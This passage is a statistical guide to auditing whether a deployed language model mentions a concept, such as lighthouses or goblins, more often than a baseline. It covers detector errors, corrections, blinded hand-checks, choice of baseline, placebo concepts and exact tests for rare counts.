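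Counting mentions per thousand words removes this effect but lets a single answer inflate the rate. Suppose 1,000 answers of 300 words contain 12 mentions, each in a different answer, for a rate of 0.04 per thousand words. If one of those answers is a sea story that uses the word 30 times, the rate more than triples to 0.14. Mentions within an answer aren't independent, since a model that has introduced a lighthouse will go on writing about it.

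Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026), in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, found a case where the two kinds of measure gave opposite results. They had eight models write search queries for people who knew only a short backstory, such as a worry about mad cow disease after a trip to Britain. A concept counted as intruding if it was prominent in the documents the person had yet to find but missing from both the backstory and real people's queries. They compared a generic prompt with one that asked the model to write as an expert, across 77,004 queries.

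| Measure | Generic prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Intruding concepts as a share of all non-generic concepts | 6.84% | 5.60% |
| Queries with at least one intruding concept | 33.5% | 41.5% |
| Average length in tokens | 12.2 | 17.9 |

The expert prompt looks better on the first measure and worse on the second because its queries were longer. More of them contained an intruding concept, but each such concept appeared among more ordinary ones. If every token had the same chance of starting an intrusion, the extra length alone would raise the share of queries containing one from 33.5% to about 45%, more than the observed rise. The ratio also depends on the unit counted. When Ma and colleagues counted single tokens instead of whole concepts, the expert prompt had the higher ratio.

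The share of responses that contain the concept is the better main measure, because it matches what users notice and a single long story can't dominate it. The auditor should report average response length next to it. If the lengths differ, a second count using only the first 200 words of each response shows whether the difference in share remains. This count misses concepts that tend to appear late, such as in a closing metaphor, so it is only a check on the main measure.

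### How detector errors hide a small rise

A detector's sensitivity is the share of real mentions that it marks, and its specificity is the share of clean responses that it leaves unmarked. The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity. If p is the true rate, the rate the auditor will read is

$$\tilde{p} = \text{Se} \cdot p + (1 - \text{Sp})(1 - p)$$

Even a seemingly accurate judge can overstate how often a rare concept appears. If the true rate is 1%, then 1,000 responses contain 10 real mentions. A judge with 90% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate marks 9 of these, along with about 20 of the 990 clean responses. The measured rate is 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the hits are false.

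If a reference model has a true rate of 0.4% and a served model has a true rate of 0.9%, the judge's measured rates will be about 2.35% and 2.8%. The ratio between them shrinks from 2.25 to about 1.2, which looks small. The difference shrinks much less, from 0.5 to 0.44 percentage points, because false positives add nearly the same amount to both rates. But they also add about 20 hits per thousand responses, and random variation in those hits makes a half-point difference harder to detect.

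When the concept is rare, missed mentions distort the results less than false positives do. The detectors below are invented, and the true rates are again 0.4% and 0.9%.

| Detector | Sensitivity | False positives | Reads 0.4% as | Reads 0.9% as | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous judge | 90% | 2% | 2.35% | 2.79% | 1.19 |
| Strict word list | 60% | 0.05% | 0.29% | 0.59% | 2.03 |
| Judge, with every hit checked by hand | 90% | 0% | 0.36% | 0.81% | 2.25 |

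The strict word list misses four in ten mentions but preserves most of the ratio. Because it catches fewer mentions, the auditor needs more responses to collect the same number of hits.

A false-positive rate of 2% is plausible. When Xenos and colleagues ran an unsteered model through 20-turn conversations, their judge found the target concept in about 2% of the model's replies. Some of these mentions were surely real, since one of the concepts was islands and geographical locations. The only way to separate the concept's natural rate from the judge's mistakes is to read the replies.

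### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the auditor knows the detector's error rates, solving the formula above for p gives an estimate of the true rate:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\tilde{p} + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language-model judges. In the example with a measured rate of 2.88%, the correction gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 0.01, the true rate of 1%. The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that guesses, so the correction requires a detector that does better than chance, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out.

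The auditor has to estimate both error rates from labelled responses, and for a rare concept the main problem is uncertainty in the false-positive rate. Suppose the judge wrongly marks 10 of 500 responses that people labelled clean. The estimated false-positive rate is 2%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1% to 3.6%. With a measured rate of 2.88%, the lower end implies a true rate of 2.0% and the upper end implies a negative one. With a range that wide, the auditor can't tell whether the true rate rose from 0.4% to 0.9%.

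Corrected estimates are sometimes negative. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one film catalogue rested on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. A common remedy is to replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a classifier with a false-positive rate of 3.2%, so any measured rate below 3.2% becomes zero. A sensible way to get an interval, also used in that paper, is to redraw the data and both error rates 10,000 times, apply the formula each time, and see how far the results spread. An auditor should redraw whole prompts, since responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other.

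Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, cites earlier work showing that the variance of the corrected estimate grows as 1/J², so halving J quadruples it. With a weak detector, the corrected rate can have a larger average error than the raw one. The correction also can't recover what the detector never flagged. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on customer-transaction agents, the judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, so reweighting its flags could not show how many failures there were. An auditor whose detector returns no hits therefore needs to know the detector's sensitivity before concluding that the concept is absent.

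The correction is often of limited use for comparing two models. If the detector has the same error rates on both, the false positives cancel in the difference, and the correction only divides that difference by J. This changes the estimated size of the rise but adds no evidence that the rate rose.

### Different errors on different models

It is risky to assume that the judge's error rate is the same for both models. If the judge wrongly marks 2.0% of the reference model's clean responses and 2.5% of the served model's, it creates a false rise of half a percentage point, as large as the real one in the example. The error rates could differ if the served model writes longer or more figurative answers. They could also differ if the amplified direction covers ships and storms as well as lighthouses, because a lenient judge may count a harbour as a lighthouse.

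Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general formula. The measured difference between two groups exceeds the true one by b₁ − b₂, where for each group

$$b = \alpha(1 - p) - \beta p$$

Here α is the false-positive rate, β is the share of real cases missed, and p is the true rate. When the concept is rare, b is nearly equal to α, so even a small difference in false-positive rates changes the result by about the same amount.

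Crayton's case study asked six models about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, then applied different kinds of pressure and counted unsupported claims. The automatic scorer's overall F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of hits that are real, was 0.916. Yet its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. On 300 matched cases, a prompt expressing certainty raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt according to the scorer, but by 2.3 points according to the reference rater, with an interval that included zero. For another comparison, the corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

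These numbers are uncertain because the 33.3% comes from 7 errors in 21 responses, a statistical test didn't rule out equal false-positive rates, and the reference rater was a language model. The overstatement on the matched cases is harder to dismiss because both raters labelled the same responses.

Fiedler shows that correcting for measurement errors can make an estimate worse. He compared two models' accuracy on biology questions and corrected both with error rates measured on only one. The true difference was positive, but the corrected estimate was negative with high confidence. Auditors should therefore use labelled responses from each model to measure the detector's errors on that model.

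### Checking hits by hand

When there are few hits, reading them all is better than correcting for the false ones. In the example above, the judge flags about 24 of 1,000 responses from one model and 28 of 1,000 from the other. One person can read those 52 responses in an afternoon, and removing the false hits restores the ratio of 2.25, apart from chance variation. When there are too many hits to read, the auditor can check a random sample of each model's hits and multiply that model's hit count by the share of the sample that proved real.

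Hand-checking works only if the checker doesn't know which model wrote the text. Someone who expects the served model to be amplified may count "beacon of hope" as a hit there and reject the same phrase from the reference model. The auditor should shuffle the responses together and remove any model or company name. The checker shouldn't see the detector's verdict either, because people tend to agree with a verdict they've been shown. The labelling form in the recommender study displayed the judge's verdict. If the detector flagged every response in the pile, the checker knows the verdict anyway, so the auditor should mix in a similar number of responses it didn't flag.

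As further safeguards, Xenos and colleagues never showed a rater two responses to the same instruction, and they required each rater to pass two test items. One item was a response to an unrelated translation request, for which the correct concept rating was 0.

Automated judges need the same blinding, and ideally come from a different company than the models under test. Agreement between two automated judges is weak evidence that either is right. When Ma and colleagues asked models and people whether a searcher would need research to know a concept, agreement between models reached a kappa of 0.791, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but agreement between models and people was only 0.21 to 0.37. Spotting a mention of a lighthouse is easier, but models could still share mistakes on borderline metaphors.

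Reading the responses a detector marked doesn't reveal what it missed, and reading random unmarked ones is slow because misses are rare. At a true rate of 0.4%, a detector with 90% sensitivity misses less than one mention per thousand responses. It is quicker to insert passing mentions, some of them paraphrased, into 100 ordinary responses and count how many the detector marks. If it marks 90, its sensitivity to such mentions is probably between 83% and 94%. Real intrusions may be subtler than planted ones, so this estimate is likely to be somewhat too high.

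### Setting incoherent responses apart

Strong steering can break a model's writing, and broken text often contains the concept. In the 20-turn conversations of Xenos and colleagues, a standard steering vector kept the concept in about half of the replies throughout, but the share of replies that were at least somewhat fluent fell from 65% to 13%, largely because the model got stuck in loops. Counting only whether the concept appeared would give a steady intrusion rate of about 50% and miss that most of the replies had become unreadable.

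An auditor should judge coherence separately and sort the responses into coherent ones with the concept, coherent ones without it, and incoherent ones. The main rate is the number of coherent responses with the concept divided by the number of all responses. Incoherent responses stay in the total because dropping them would skew the rate for whichever model produced more of them. The auditor also reports the share of incoherent responses for each model, since a rise in that share suggests that the model has changed, even if the concept never appears.

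Only a fluency rating of 0 should count as incoherent, and a person should confirm it, because people and judges disagree about fluency. People gave 77% of the 296 responses the top rating, while the judge gave 175 of them a 1. An answer that stops mid-sentence at the length limit is still coherent, and if it mentions a lighthouse before the cut, it is a hit.

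## Finding the concept's natural rate

If a model mentions lighthouses in 1.2% of its answers, somebody may have amplified the concept, or the model may always have mentioned them this often and users have only now noticed. The auditor needs the concept's natural rate to tell which.

*Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on habits such as stock praise and overused words. It warns that raw frequency is not enough to identify a habit, because technical terms need repeating and reassurance suits someone who has described a personal trouble. It also proposes counting the responses in which an annotator finds at least one use of the pattern unnecessary or inappropriate. That count suits logs of real traffic, where some people did ask about bridges. On a neutral battery, subtracting a natural rate works better, because mild amplification also makes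 sensible mentions more frequent and the annotator's count would leave those out. Any good reason to mention a bridge applies equally to both models, so the mentions it produces cancel in the subtraction.

### Natural rates differ from prompt to prompt

The most precise figures on natural rates come from PosteriorBench, which Xun and colleagues built to compare ways of finding rare responses. They sampled Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, 50 million times on each of 20 prompts, so even a rate of 1 in 100,000 yields about 500 hits and a standard error under 5% of the estimate. The table gives hits per 100,000 responses on the prompts with the lowest, median and highest rates, among those with at least 500 hits.

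| Behaviour | Lowest | Median | Highest | Highest / lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a goblin | 2.4 (meaning of "get sandbagged") | 11 (review of *The Old Man and the Sea*) | 79 (fan fiction with Godzilla) | 33 |
| Mentions ChatGPT | 1.0 (script for a wrestling match) | 5.1 (list of social networking tools) | 369 (getting AI to make a video of a speech) | 362 |
| Uses an em dash | 358 (list of social networking tools) | 2,470 (review of *The Old Man and the Sea*) | 7,870 ("what if lightning cures you") | 22 |

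The goblin rate varied 33-fold across the 8 prompts that produced enough goblins to qualify, even though nobody had amplified anything in this model. The other 12 prompts had rates below about 1 per 100,000, so the range over all 20 prompts is at least 79-fold.

Some of these prompts would fail a neutrality screening. A request for help with an AI video, for example, is a good reason to mention ChatGPT. But the rate of goblin mentions was more than four times as high for a book review about an old fisherman as for a question about slang, even though the review gives no more reason to mention goblins. A prompt can also have a high rate for one concept and a low rate for another. The question about social networking tools had the lowest rate of em dashes but a middling rate of ChatGPT mentions, so an auditor can't measure how "permissive" each prompt is once and apply the result to every concept.

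The 50-token response limit affects the prompts unequally. The user who asked for a 300-word review got about the first 40 words. If goblins were equally likely at every point, a full review of about 400 tokens would contain one nearly eight times as often, in about 89 of 100,000 responses. A question about slang needs a much shorter answer, so lifting the limit would raise its goblin rate less. Because of the limit, and because models differ in how often they mention goblins, the auditor shouldn't use these figures as natural rates for a different system.

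In an ordinary audit, nobody can estimate the natural rate for each prompt. At 2.4 per 100,000, a thousand responses will almost certainly contain no goblin at all. What the auditor can do is give both models the same prompts and the same number of responses to each. If r_j is the rate on prompt j, the average difference over J prompts is

$$D = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left(r_j^{\text{served}} - r_j^{\text{reference}}\right)$$

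Each estimate in this sum is very noisy, but every prompt's natural rate is subtracted from the served model's rate on the same prompt. The sum can still depend mostly on a few prompts. If the battery consisted of the three goblin prompts, the fan-fiction request would supply 85% of the natural hits, and tripling the rate on the slang question would raise the total by only 5%. The number of prompts that show an increase is therefore worth checking alongside the overall figure.

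### How a change of requests can imitate an amplification

People often begin to suspect a problem when reading logs of real conversations, where the two models answered different requests. Suppose a chatbot receives only three kinds of request and mentions goblins at the rates above. In April a fan-fiction site links to the chatbot, and the mix of requests changes.

| Request | Goblins per 100,000 | Share in March | Share in April |
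|---|---|---|---|
| Slang questions | 2.4 | 60% | 30% |
| Book reviews | 11 | 30% | 30% |
| Fan fiction | 79 | 10% | 40% |

The overall rate in March is 0.6 × 2.4 + 0.3 × 11 + 0.1 × 79 = 12.6 per 100,000. In April it is 35.6, so goblins appear 2.8 times as often even though the model is the same.

Standardisation removes this effect by applying the same shares to both periods. Suppose an update in April also raised the rate on every kind of request by half, to 3.6, 16.5 and 118.5. The overall April rate is then 53.4 per 100,000, which is 4.2 times the March rate of 12.6. Weighting the April rates by the March shares gives 0.6 × 3.6 + 0.3 × 16.5 + 0.1 × 118.5 = 19.0, which is 1.5 times the March rate and matches the real change. The new visitors account for the remaining factor of 2.8.

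When the April log is too small to give a rate for each kind of request, the auditor can calculate the expected number of hits instead:

$$E = \sum_g n_g\, r_g^{\text{reference}}$$

Here n_g is the number of April responses in group g. For 100,000 responses, the March rates predict 35.6 hits. If the log contains 53, the ratio of observed to expected hits is again about 1.5.

A change in the mix of traffic can also hide an amplification or be mistaken for a fix. When OpenAI retired the "Nerdy" personality in March 2026, the goblin rate in its production traffic fell. Judging by that personality's share of goblin mentions, the overall rate would have fallen by about two thirds even if the model's behaviour under every other setting had stayed the same.

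Standardisation only corrects for the groups the auditor has defined. If the fan-fiction writers moved from Godzilla to Tolkien between March and April, goblins would become more common within that group, and the weights would not correct for the change. A frozen battery avoids this problem if both models answer every prompt. If a safety filter blocks the served model's answers to a third of the story prompts, the auditor should compare the models on the prompts that both answered and report the blocked share separately.

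### Five baselines, from best to worst

The best source of a natural rate is the same model without the suspected change. With an open model, the auditor removes the steering vector and runs the battery again. With a commercial model, the unchanged version may be a dated snapshot that the developer still offers. If the system prompt, sampling settings and length limit match, any difference beyond chance between the two runs should come from the suspected change.

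This is easy to get wrong because the model behind a name in an interface can change. According to the review by Wu and colleagues, Xiaomi launched MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026 and replaced it three days later, under the same name, with a version less prone to repetition. An auditor who collected reference responses on the 24th and served responses on the 26th would have compared two models without knowing it. Auditors can reduce this risk by sending the prompts to both systems during the same hours, in shuffled order, and by recording the time of every response.

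**An earlier version** of the model is often the closest comparison available to an outsider. However, the update may also have brought longer answers, a different default tone and newer training text, any of which could affect the rate. The earlier version may also have the habit already. OpenAI first clearly noticed its models' frequent mentions of goblins after the launch of GPT-5.1 but wrote that the pattern may have started earlier, in which case even the previous model would give too high a natural rate. Testing several earlier versions is better than testing one because it shows how much the rate ordinarily varies between releases.

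**Sibling models**, such as the smaller and larger versions in the same family, answer in the same week as the served model. They can differ from it because of their size, but a more serious problem is that they may share its training data and therefore the same amplification of the concept. Finding no difference from a sibling is therefore only weak evidence that the served model is normal, though a large difference is good evidence that something about it is unusual.

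**A pool of other developers' models** is less likely to share a quirk of one company's training. But each developer's models favor certain words, and the served model may mention lighthouses more often than its competitors do because of this ordinary difference in vocabulary. Using several models at least prevents one competitor's quirks from setting the natural rate.

**Human text on the same requests** comes last. Little of it exists, because people rarely write answers to chatbot prompts, and using text on other subjects brings back the problem of a different mix of subjects. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, got round this by cutting news sentences from 2020 and 2021 in half. GPT-4.1-mini continued each first half, and the journalist's second half served as the human answer to the same request. Some form of "emphasize" appeared in 16 of the human continuations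 and 5,180 of the model's, out of 100,000 each. Nobody had steered the model towards emphasis, so an ordinary model can look amplified by a factor of about 300 when compared with a human baseline.

A close relative of the served model may share the amplification, which would hide it. A more distant model may differ for other reasons and make the concept's rate look falsely high in the served model. An auditor without the unaltered model should therefore compare against at least one of each. A rate higher than those of both a sibling and a pool of competitors is stronger evidence of amplification than a rate higher than only one of them.

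### Comparing many words at once

To rank words by how much the model overuses them, Juzek first computed each word's windowed prevalence, the share of continuations in which the word appears within a 12-token window. The window corrects for length, just as comparing only the first 200 words of each answer does, but an auditor would need a much longer window than 12 tokens.

If c(w) is the number of windows that contain word w, out of N, the estimated prevalence is

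$$\ell(w) = \frac{c(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}}{N + 1}$$

Adding the half is called Jeffreys smoothing. It keeps the estimate above zero when the count is zero, so a ratio always exists. The log prevalence ratio then compares the model (M) with the humans (H):

$$\text{LPR}(w) = \log \frac{\ell_M(w)}{\ell_H(w)}$$

The log ratio is 0 if the two use the word equally often and positive if the model uses it more. For "emphasize", it is log(5,180.5 / 16.5) = 5.75.

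Smoothing keeps the ratio finite, but a ratio based on very few reference hits is still unreliable. "Additionally" appeared in none of the human windows and 421 of the model's, for a ratio of 421.5 / 0.5 = 843. A single human use would have cut that to 281. In a small audit where the served model has 12 hits in 1,000 responses, the smoothed ratio is 25 when the reference model has no hits, 8.3 when it has one and 2.8 when it has four. Juzek reduces the problem by ranking only words that the model used at least 20 times. An auditor shouldn't discard a suspected concept because it is rare, and should print the counts next to every ratio.

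Juzek's robustness checks also indicate how similar the baselines are. He repeated the English ranking with other settings and models, then calculated the rank correlation with the original, where 1 means an identical order.

| Compared with GPT-4.1-mini | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Same model, other random seeds | 0.96 |
| Siblings: GPT-4.1-nano, full GPT-4.1 | 0.96, 0.91 |
| Earlier versions, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o | 0.86 to 0.96 |
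| Same model, empty system prompt | 0.90 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.85 |
| Gemini | 0.46 |

Siblings and earlier versions are about equally close, so their order in the ranking above is debatable. The choice of competitor matters a great deal, since Haiku was nearly as close as the most distant of the earlier GPT models, while Gemini was far away. Emptying the system prompt changed the ranking about as much as switching to some other models, which is a strong reason to match system prompts before any comparison. The correlations are based on different numbers of words and samples, so small differences between them mean little.

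A high correlation across thousands of words also provides almost no information about any one of them. If an update tripled the rate of "lighthouse" and left all other words alone, the correlation would hardly change. The correlation helps in choosing a reference model, but the auditor still has to measure the suspected concept's rate on that model.

### Extrapolating from the past

An older approach, from research on scientific writing, needs no reference model because it predicts the natural frequency from a trend. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, adapted it from studies of excess mortality, which compare the deaths in a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. They used 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they extended the line through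 its frequencies in 2021 and 2022 to get an expected frequency q for 2024, and compared it with the observed frequency p:

$$\delta = p - q, \qquad r = \frac{p}{q}$$

The frequency gap δ highlights common words, and the frequency ratio r highlights rare ones. "Potential" had a gap of 0.052, meaning that the share of abstracts containing it was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. "Delves" was much rarer but had a ratio of 28.

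To find out whether such jumps were normal, Kobak and colleagues ran the same analysis on every year back to 2013. No word had a gap above 0.01 in any year before the COVID-19 pandemic. The ratios were less clear-cut. "Zika" reached 40.4 in 2017, higher than "delves" in 2024, because of an epidemic, but no one could have identified that cause from the numbers alone. The 2024 words also stood out because they were mostly stylistic verbs and adjectives, while the words that surged in earlier years were largely nouns for new topics.

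Someone who had run the same set of prompts on every release of a chatbot could extrapolate in the same way, but it would be risky. Word frequencies in biomedical writing are averaged over more than a million abstracts a year and drift fairly smoothly. A model changes all at once when its developer replaces it, so a line through two releases is a poor forecast of the third.

The same research has made recent human text harder to use as a baseline. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, fitted a line to each marker word's frequency over the 60 months before 2023. They estimate that by December 2025, 89% of the open-access biomedical papers they studied contained some text that a language model had written or edited. They describe any group of texts as a mixture:

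$$q = (1 - \beta)\, p_{\text{human}} + \beta\, p_{\text{LLM}}$$

In their notation, q is the observed frequency of a word and β is the share of texts written with a model's help. Suppose people use a word in 0.1% of their texts and models use it in 1%. If β is one half, q is 0.55%. With q as the human baseline, models appear to use the word less than twice as often as people do, when they actually use it ten times as often. Text from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 avoids this problem but is out of date. Holzwarth and colleagues say that extrapolating from it grows more tenuous each year, because people may have begun to copy or avoid the words that models overuse.

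### Placebo concepts

Often the auditor has only the served model and some competitors. The lighthouse rate is 1.2% on the served model and 0.4% on the competitors, but the gap might reflect ordinary differences in vocabulary between the models. To find out how large such gaps usually are, the auditor measures several dozen placebo concepts, which nobody suspects, on the same responses. The auditor then checks whether the lighthouse gap lies outside the spread of the placebo gaps.

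The placebos should be concepts that resemble the suspect one but that the auditor has no reason to suspect. For a lighthouse, that means concrete things with one common name and one main sense, which the battery's prompts don't call for and which the other models mention about as often as lighthouses. The last condition matters most, because chance can change a small count by a larger proportion. If the other models' rate predicts 12 hits for the served model, the count will usually fall between 6 and 19 by chance alone. If it predicts 3, the usual range is 0 to 7, so a rare placebo's count can be more than double the prediction by chance. The auditor chooses the list from the other models' responses before looking at the served model's, and uses the same type of detector for every concept on it.

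For each concept k, the auditor then computes a smoothed log ratio of the served model (S) to the other models combined (O), where h is the number of hits and n the number of responses:

$$L_k = \log\frac{h_k^S + \tfrac{1}{2}}{n_S + 1} - \log\frac{h_k^O + \tfrac{1}{2}}{n_O + 1}$$

The invented counts below assume 3,000 responses from the served model and 3,000 from each of four other models. The last column gives the ratio before taking the logarithm.

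| Concept | Served model, hits in 3,000 | Other models, hits in 12,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse (suspect) | 36 | 48 | 3.0 |
| Violin | 20 | 46 | 1.8 |
| Greenhouse | 14 | 52 | 1.1 |
| Windmill | 9 | 44 | 0.9 |
| Ferry | 6 | 50 | 0.5 |

Suppose the full list has 39 placebos, all with ratios between 0.5 and 1.8. The lighthouse, at 3.0, is then the highest of 40, which would have a 1 in 40 chance of happening if nothing set it apart from the placebos. If one placebo had reached 2.9, the model's ordinary behavior could produce a ratio nearly as large as the lighthouse's.

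The placebos show how far the served model departs from the others on ordinary concepts, but not how much models vary on lighthouses in particular. To measure this, the auditor treats each of the four other models in turn as the suspect and compares its lighthouse rate with the rest. If one of them also has three times the rate of its peers, lighthouses are a concept on which models differ. Four models give only a rough idea of this variation, so adding more is worthwhile if they are inexpensive to run.

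Juzek made a similar comparison in news writing. He took the 20 words that GPT-4.1-mini overused most in each language and tracked their frequency in real news from 2020–2021 to 2023–2024. They rose by 15.1% on average across the languages, while 20 matched words, which the model used about as often as people did, fell by 4.5%. The mix of news sources may have changed between the two periods, and the collection lacks the information needed to adjust for that. He used the matched words partly because such a change should affect both sets. A significance test on the overused words alone would have been a poor guide, because their change in frequency was statistically significant in all 34 languages, including the eight where they became rarer.

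### When placebos mislead

The method can miss an amplification if the placebos are too close to the suspect. The training that made OpenAI's models mention goblins more often also raised trolls, ogres and raccoons, so goblins would have looked typical if compared with those words. Placebos from an unrelated subject avoid this problem, but if they are too different in kind, their spread no longer indicates how much a word like the suspect ordinarily varies.

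The placebo method also fails when the other models overuse the same concept, because it measures how unusual a model is among its peers. The four models that Hamilton and Mimno tested put lighthouses in about half of the stories they wrote for bare requests. In a comparison with those four, a fifth model that does the same will look normal.

A rise in one concept is harder to detect when the served model is unusual in many ways. If its vocabulary is as far from the pool's as Gemini's was from GPT-4.1-mini's, the placebo ratios may run from 0.2 to 5, and a tripling would fall well within that range. The auditor can then conclude only that the test was too weak to detect a rise of that size. Longer answers or a more playful persona can also push most of the ratios up together. When that happens, the distance of the suspect's ratio from the middle of the placebo ratios matters more than its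 distance from 1.

False alarms come mainly from how people come to suspect a concept. They suspect lighthouses because they have seen several, but among a few hundred concepts, some will appear well above the pool's rate by chance. If the auditor searches the stored responses for the most extreme concept and then compares it with placebos on those same responses, its rate will fall outside their spread because it was chosen for being extreme. The auditor has to choose the concept without using these responses or draw fresh ones after naming it.

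Even a well-chosen suspected concept can fall outside the spread for an innocent reason. For example, a ferry company on a rocky coast may give its chatbot a system prompt that mentions many harbours and landmarks. The chatbot's rate of lighthouse mentions would then stand out against any set of placebo concepts. Running the other models under the same system prompt would show whether the prompt was responsible, but an outside auditor usually can't see that prompt.

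## Testing whether the rate is raised

Suppose the lighthouse auditor gives all 300 neutral prompts to both models and collects ten responses per prompt from each. After the hand-check, the reference model has 12 hits in 3,000 responses and the served model has 27. These invented counts give rates of 0.4% and 0.9%, a difference of 0.5 percentage points and a ratio of 2.25. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) uses the same two rates for misaligned answers as an example of a result that means little without an error analysis. A model's responses vary from run to run, so two runs of an unchanged model would also give different counts.

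### An exact test for a few dozen hits

If the two models mention lighthouses equally often, each of the 39 hits is as likely to have come from one as from the other, because both gave 3,000 responses. The auditor therefore needs to know how often 39 tosses of a fair coin produce 27 or more heads:

$$p = \sum_{k=27}^{39} \binom{39}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{39} \approx 0.012$$

If the two models were identical, a split at least this lopsided toward the served model would occur in about one in 84 comparisons. The one-sided test is appropriate only because users had complained of too many lighthouses before anyone counted. If the auditor would also have reported a decrease, the test should be two-sided, which doubles the p-value to 0.024.

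The test works because hits are rare. As Cunen (2026) notes in *Optimal inference via confidence distributions for two-by-two tables modelled as Poisson pairs*, a count of rare events in a large sample nearly follows a Poisson distribution. Once we fix the total of two Poisson counts, each count follows a binomial distribution, a step that *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) uses to compare two rates. If the models gave different numbers of responses, the binomial probability is no longer one half. With 3,000 responses from the served model and 6,000 from the reference model, each hit would have a one in three chance of coming from the served model if the two rates were equal.

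The same coin-flip model gives an interval for the ratio of the served model's rate to the other model's. The served model produced 27 of the 39 hits, or 69%, and the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for that share runs from 52.4% to 83.0%. When both models give equally many responses, a share π corresponds to a ratio of π / (1 − π), so the interval for the ratio runs from 1.1 to 4.9. *Binomial and ratio-of-Poisson-means frequentist confidence intervals* (2009) describes this conversion.

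For the difference, the auditor can start from a Wilson interval for each rate:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With z = 1.96, this gives 0.23% to 0.70% for the reference model and 0.62% to 1.31% for the served model. Newcombe's method combines them. If l and u are the lower and upper ends of each interval, the lower end for the difference is

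$$(\hat p_S - \hat p_R) - \sqrt{(\hat p_S - l_S)^2 + (u_R - \hat p_R)^2}$$

and the upper end follows in the same way with the roles of l and u exchanged. The result is 0.09 to 0.94 percentage points. The two separate intervals overlap between 0.62% and 0.70%, yet the interval for the difference excludes zero, so checking whether two error bars overlap is not a valid test.

### Why the usual formula fails

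Most evaluation reports use a normal approximation, which divides the difference by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{\hat p_S - \hat p_R}{\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_S(1-\hat p_S)}{n_S} + \frac{\hat p_R(1-\hat p_R)}{n_R}}} = \frac{0.005}{0.00207} \approx 2.4$$

The corresponding one-sided p-value is 0.008, so even with 39 hits the approximation overstates the evidence by about a third. With fewer hits it can fail completely. An auditor who collects only 300 responses from a model with a rate of 0.4% has a 30% chance of seeing no hits. The estimated rate and its estimated standard error are then both zero, so the formula gives an interval of zero width, which implies certainty that the model never mentions lighthouses. The Wilson interval for zero hits in 300 responses extends to 1.3%, so it includes the true rate.

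Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with smaller samples. The paper warns against using the approximation below a few hundred data points, but for a rare concept the number of hits matters more than the number of responses. Even with 3,000 responses, one to three hits give an interval that extends below zero. Bootstrap intervals also failed in the simulations. For a rare concept, they can fail because resampling 300 responses without a lighthouse can only produce samples without one.

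Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals for a single rate and a Bayesian calculation for comparing two. The auditor starts from a uniform prior on each rate, draws many values from Beta(1 + hits, 1 + misses) for each model, and subtracts one model's draws from the other's. In the example, the served model has the higher rate in about 99.2% of draws. The uniform prior in effect adds one hit to each model, which lowers the ratio from 2.25 to about 2.15. This effect is small with 39 hits but would be large with three hits against none.

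The ratio is still undefined when the reference model has no hits, and *Best estimator for bivariate Poisson regression* (2021) advises against estimating a ratio when either group's expected count is below one. The coin test still works when the reference model has no hits. For example, six hits against none give a p-value of 1/64.

### Ten answers to one prompt

The calculations so far treat the 3,000 responses from each model as independent, although they come from only 300 prompts. Suppose that three prompts supply 16 of the served model's 27 hits (6, 5 and 5 out of ten responses), that its other 11 hits fall on 11 different prompts, and that the reference model's 12 hits fall on 12 other prompts. Most of the excess would come from those three prompts, and a different sample of 300 prompts might easily have included none like them.

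The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures this clustering. Pair each served response with a reference response to the same prompt, and score the pair 1 if only the served model mentions a lighthouse, −1 if only the reference model does, and 0 otherwise. Then ρ is the correlation between two such scores on the same prompt, and in this arrangement it is 0.2. With m responses per prompt, the design effect, the factor by which repeated samples inflate the variance, is

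$$1 + (m - 1)\rho = 1 + 9 \times 0.2 = 2.8$$

The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of 2.8, so z falls from 2.4 to 1.4, for a one-sided p-value of about 0.075. Each model's 3,000 responses carry about as much information on the difference as 1,070 responses to separate prompts would.

For a rare concept, even a correlation of ρ = 0.2 means that a few prompts account for most of the rise. If the 39 hits fell on 39 different prompts, ρ would be close to zero and the original result would still hold. The auditor should therefore estimate the clustering from the data.

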